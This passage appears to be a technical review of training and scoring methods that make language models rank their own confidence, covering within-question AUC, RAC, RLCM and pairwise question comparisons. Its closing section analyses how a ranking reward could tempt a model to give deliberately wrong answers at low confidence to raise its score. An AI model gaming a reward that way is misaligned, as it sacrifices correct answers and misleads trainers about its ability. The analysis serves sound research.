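| Sending doubtful answers to a doctor or a larger model | Answers to different questions |
| Deciding how many attempts to make | Questions, by how often the model solves them |
| Stopping a long chain of reasoning early | Stages of a solution |

A loss that depends only on differences in confidence between attempts at one question can't correct the first example. Adding the same amount $b_q$ to the confidence of every attempt at question $q$ leaves those differences unchanged:

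$$(s_i+b_q)-(s_j+b_q)=s_i-s_j.$$

Such a loss never teaches a model to be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones.

### What token probabilities separate

Almost all the pairs in a pooled AUC come from different questions, so it reveals little about attempts at the same question. If $w$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{diff}},$$

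where $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{diff}}$ are the shares of correctly ordered pairs in each group, counting ties as half.

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities for five open models on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, only about 1% of pairs came from the same question. One of their two best confidence scores was the logit gap, the difference between the raw scores of the most likely and twentieth most likely next tokens, averaged over the response. It ordered 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs correctly, for a pooled AUC of 0.799. Ordering every same-question pair correctly would have raised the pooled AUC only to about 0.803.

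The table gives the logit gap's results by model. The last column is the chance that, of two questions with different success rates, the one the model solves more often has the higher average score.

| Model | AUC within a question | Correct order of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 |
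| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 |

In every model, the score was better at identifying easy questions than at identifying correct attempts. The average log-probability of the most likely token, a measure closely related to perplexity, did worse. Its AUC among attempts at the same question was at or below chance for both Qwen models and Gemma 4-26B.

Part of the advantage across questions arises because the two comparisons include different questions. An AUC within a question can be calculated only if the model answers that question both correctly and incorrectly. The comparison across questions also includes those the model always or never solves, which are easier to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with mixed results, the logit gap's average for ordering questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666, compared with 0.615 within questions. The remaining difference could be due to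 chance.

The two kinds of information also appear at different points in a response. The first 1,000 or so tokens were about as useful as the whole response for ordering questions. But the information that separates right from wrong attempts at the same question was concentrated near the end, and short openings were barely better than chance at telling them apart. Even the tokens of the final answer reached an average within-question AUC of only 0.633.

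Zhou and colleagues used this difference to save computation. Their program keeps sampling attempts at a question until 32 have a confident opening or the total reaches 256, so hard questions get more attempts. It then takes a vote that gives more weight to attempts whose last 500 tokens were confident. A plain majority vote among 256 attempts was right 78.71% of the time. Limiting attempts cut the tokens generated by 82% and lowered accuracy to 78.44%, and weighting the votes raised it to 79.54%. The weights improved accuracy for four of the five models.

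### Clear and damaged images

RAC, the method in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), trains vision-language models on two kinds of comparison. One is between right and wrong rollouts for the same prompt. For a right rollout with stated confidence $c_i$ and a wrong one with $c_j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;0.05-(c_i-c_j)\big).$$

Suppose two correct rollouts have confidences of 0.90 and 0.70, and two incorrect ones have 0.80 and 0.60. In three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, the correct rollout's confidence is higher by at least 0.05, so the loss is zero. The remaining pair, with the correct rollout at 0.70 and the incorrect one at 0.80, has a loss of 0.15, so the average over the four pairs is 0.0375. RAC lowers the reward of both rollouts in that pair, including the correct one.

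The other comparison is between a clear image and a damaged copy with noise, fog or heavy compression. The model answers the same question eight times with each image, and RAC pairs the answers in the order of sampling. With $s$ for the severity of the damage, from 0 to 1, the loss is

$$\ell_k=\max\big(0,\;c_k^{\text{damaged}}-c_k^{\text{clear}}+m+\alpha s\big).$$

The confidence for the clear image has to be higher by at least $m+\alpha s$, a gap that can grow with the damage.

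This loss does not depend on whether the answers are right. If the model answers wrongly from the clear image with confidence 0.4 and correctly from the damaged one with confidence 0.6, the loss pushes it to reverse an order that is already right. Damage hardly affected accuracy here. After ordinary GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 63.0% of the time with clear images and 61.8% with severely damaged ones. For InternVL-3.5-8B, the figures were 43.7% and 43.6%. Confidence that matched the true chance of success would therefore barely change between clear and damaged images. The loss could still be sensible if damage made answers much less likely to be right.

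The researchers tested three models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, with clear images and five levels of damage. The averages were:

| Model | Measure | GRPO | Ranking loss added | Image loss added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Accuracy | 43.8% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 54.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | ECE | 0.359 | 0.336 | 0.358 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Accuracy | 51.4% | 54.4% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
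| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ECE | 0.329 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | 62.6% | 65.6% | 62.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ECE | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.284 |

The ranking loss alone raised accuracy for all three models but slightly worsened ECE for both Qwen models. A ranking loss isn't meant to correct the scale of confidence, so a worse ECE doesn't count against it. But the main results include no AUC or other measure of ranking, so they don't show whether RAC improved the ranking it trains.

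The Brier scores are also inconclusive. With both losses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a Brier score of 0.300, whereas a constant confidence of 0.634 would have scored 0.232. Every model in the table would have scored better by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration* attributes the gain in accuracy to the need to tell good reasoning from bad. That may be right, but some of InternVL's improvement may have another cause, because it also gained eight percentage points from the image loss alone, which carries no information about which answers are correct. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B peaked at the chosen ranking-loss weight of 0.2, so higher weights didn't help.

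### Stages of one solution

RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), which Wang, Zuo and colleagues published in April 2026, compares points within a single chain of reasoning. Confidence at these points could let a program stop early, either because the answer is already reliable or because further work looks hopeless. Training goes as follows:

1. The model writes a full solution, and the program cuts it off at several preset lengths.
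2. At each cut $b$, the model has to answer at once. It does so four times, and the share of right answers is the grade $Y_b$.
3. A probe, here a small neural network, reads the model's hidden state at the cut and estimates the chance of a right answer, $C_b$.
4. The program puts cuts with a grade of at least one half in a good group, $B^+$, and the rest in a bad group, $B^-$.
5. The model earns 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a small multiple of the margin between the two groups.

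The margin is the difference in average confidence:

$$R_{\text{margin}}=\frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b\in B^+}C_b-\frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b\in B^-}C_b.$$

If the grades at four cuts are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the probe gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the margin is $0.8-0.35=0.45$.

When one group is empty, its average counts as 0. On an easy question where every cut is good, the margin is the average confidence, so the reward favors higher confidence at every stage. Where every cut is bad, it favors lower confidence at every stage. In both cases, the reward pushes confidence towards 1 or 0 instead of comparing the two groups. The push is the same for a stage with a 60% chance of success as for one with a 100% chance.

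Even with both groups present, a score can achieve a good margin without judging the reasoning. Solutions often start without enough work to support an answer and reach one later. A score that rose with the number of tokens would order the stages of such a solution perfectly, just as a score based on difficulty orders questions without separating attempts at the same question.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues train the probe, without changing the language model, using a logarithmic penalty on the gap between $C_b$ and $Y_b$, which is a proper scoring rule. They use the margin only to train the language model, by rewarding solutions whose hidden states the probe can separate. RLCM therefore combines a ranking reward with direct training for absolute calibration, so a low ECE can't be attributed to the ranking reward alone.

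Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the results on five mathematics benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (science) were:

| Training | Confidence score | Math: accuracy | Math: ECE | Code: accuracy | Code: ECE | Science: accuracy | Science: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | Probe | 54.3% | 0.101 | 32.6% | 0.182 | 28.0% | 0.263 |
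| GRPO | Probe | 62.1% | 0.130 | 38.0% | 0.130 | 36.0% | 0.054 |
| RLCR | Stated | 61.0% | 0.189 | 36.1% | 0.218 | 17.3% | 0.517 |
| RLCM | Probe | 61.8% | 0.091 | 38.9% | 0.051 | 37.1% | 0.044 |

RLCM kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy in mathematics and had a lower average ECE. GRPO had a lower ECE on one of the five mathematics benchmarks, AMC (0.045 compared with 0.070). The researchers trained RLCM's probe alongside the model throughout, but fitted GRPO's probe afterwards on about 10,000 examples from 80 problems.

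The comparison with RLCR is harder to interpret because it compares a probe with RLCR's stated confidence. A probe on the RLCR model might have done much better. This version of RLCR also seems to have had other problems. Its accuracy on GPQA was 17.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a separate plot, its average stated confidence is 0.23, but the reported errors imply an average of at least 0.58 on every benchmark. The plot may come from other data.

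A fairer test of ranking comes from four versions of RLCM that all use a probe. They apply either a squared (Brier) penalty or a margin reward, to the final answer only or to several stages. The ECEs were:

| Reward for confidence | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, final answer | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Margin, final answer | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.201 |
| Squared penalty, several stages | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
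| Margin, several stages (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

Applying the squared penalty at several stages, instead of only to the final answer, reduced ECE by 46% to 71%. Replacing that penalty with the margin then helped less, and hardly at all on AIME 2024. Most of RLCM's advantage over a penalty on the final answer therefore came from grading more stages rather than from comparing them.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues turned to margins because they found a trade-off between accuracy and ECE when they varied the weight of a Brier penalty. For weights up to 1, the reward with this penalty passes Tan and colleagues' test, so an incentive to answer wrongly doesn't explain the trade-off. It may come from noisy marks, or from GRPO rewarding or penalizing the reasoning for the confidence.

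RLCM also made confidence more useful for choosing among attempts, although it never compares one attempt with another. Weighting votes by confidence raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% for RLCM and from 71.9% to 72.3% for GRPO, but lowered it from 68.3% to 67.5% for RLCR. With early stopping on AMC, RLCM used fewer tokens than GRPO at similar target accuracies. Wang, Zuo and colleagues don't report AUC, either within or across questions.

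### Asking a model to compare questions

A model can also compare its answers without training. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which question it was more confident it had answered correctly. They matched each question with up to 15 others, chosen at random, and turned the choices into scores with methods for rating players in games.

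The simplest of these to write down is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each question a positive score $s$ and assumes that question $i$ beats question $j$ with probability

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

A question with a score of 3 should be chosen over one with a score of 1 in three out of four comparisons. The method finds the scores that best explain all the choices together, so it works even when some choices contradict each other. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, instead change after each comparison, and TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The three methods gave similar results.

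Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models of the time on 14 multiple-choice datasets. They compared this approach with asking for a number directly, and with asking 15 times and combining the answers and confidences. The average AUCs were:

| Model | One stated number | 15 answers combined | Comparisons, TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
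| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Comparisons did better than a single stated number for every model, probably in part because they produce finer scores. Combining 15 answers did better than comparisons for three of the five models, and comparisons have the higher average only because of Llama. Without Llama, the averages are 0.727 for comparisons and 0.733 for combined answers.

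The headline result looks more favorable because it uses a different measure, the average accuracy as the model answers more of the questions. On that measure, comparisons beat combined answers for four of the five models and by 1.7 percentage points on average. Like AURC, this measure depends on accuracy as well as order, and combining several answers can change which answer the model gives.

Much of the information came from the questions. When GPT-4o had to say which question was harder without seeing its answers, its score on this measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. When it instead stated a single confidence number with each answer, it scored 84.0%. Asking the model to explain its choices didn't help.

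These scores compare answers to different questions, so they suit decisions about which answers to check. They don't help someone choose among attempts at one question unless those attempts are compared too. They also depend on the other questions in the set. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so even if all the answers were right, one of them would get a confidence of 0. A user with a single question would need other questions to compare it with, and answers already marked right or wrong to turn its rating into a probability.

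### How a ranking reward could go wrong

A ranking loss can't raise confidence when every attempt in a group is right, just as it can't lower confidence when every attempt is wrong. At a success rate of 90%, 43% of groups of eight rollouts contain only right answers, and this share grows as training makes a model more accurate. RAC's image loss still works in these groups because it doesn't use the marks for right and wrong answers.

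More seriously, a model could improve its ranking by giving wrong answers on purpose, because it knows to give them low confidence. Suppose that four of eight attempts are right and the model states 0.8 for all of them because it can't tell which. The AUC is 0.5. If the model replaces two of its right answers with deliberately wrong ones at 0.1, there are two right answers and six wrong ones, which make 12 pairs. Four pairs are now in the right order and eight are ties, so the AUC rises to 0.67 while accuracy falls from 50% to 25%.

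Also rewarding correctness can remove this incentive. In the example, the average mark falls by 0.25 and the AUC rises by 0.17, so the change raises the total reward only if AUC has more than 1.5 times the weight of correctness. RAC gives its ranking loss a weight of only 0.2. The same change would reduce the ranking penalty by at most about 0.02 per rollout, far less than the 0.25 drop in the average mark.

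RLCM also gives a model little incentive to use this strategy. In the comparison of its four versions, the margin had a weight of 0.1. An attempt that is wrong at every stage, with zero confidence, earns −1. An honest attempt with a chance $q$ of success earns at least $2q-1-0.1$ on average, because the margin can't fall below −1. Giving up could earn a higher reward only when $q$ is below 5%.

Counting an empty group as 0 also discourages deliberate mistakes early in a solution. If every stage is right and has a confidence of 0.9, the margin is 0.9. Adding wrong stages with a confidence of 0.1 lowers the margin to 0.8. If RLCM gave a margin reward only to solutions with both right and wrong stages, the model could gain reward by making mistakes and then correcting them.

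RLSR's ranking reward gives a model less reason to try on hard questions. At the lowest rank in a batch of $N$ answers, an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns only $2p/N$ more on average than a deliberately wrong answer. With $p=0.3$ and the batches of 1,536 answers in RLSR's main experiments, the difference is about 0.0004.

Neither the RAC nor the RLCM experiments tested whether models give deliberately wrong answers with low confidence. The models' overall accuracy suggests that they probably don't do this often, but they could still do it on the hardest questions, where a deliberately wrong answer loses the least expected reward. When Tan and colleagues tested flawed penalties for absolute calibration, they found the greatest relative loss of accuracy on the hardest questions. Breaking accuracy down by difficulty in the same way, and measuring the share of wrong answers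 with near-zero confidence, would help to show whether a ranking reward encourages deliberately wrong answers.
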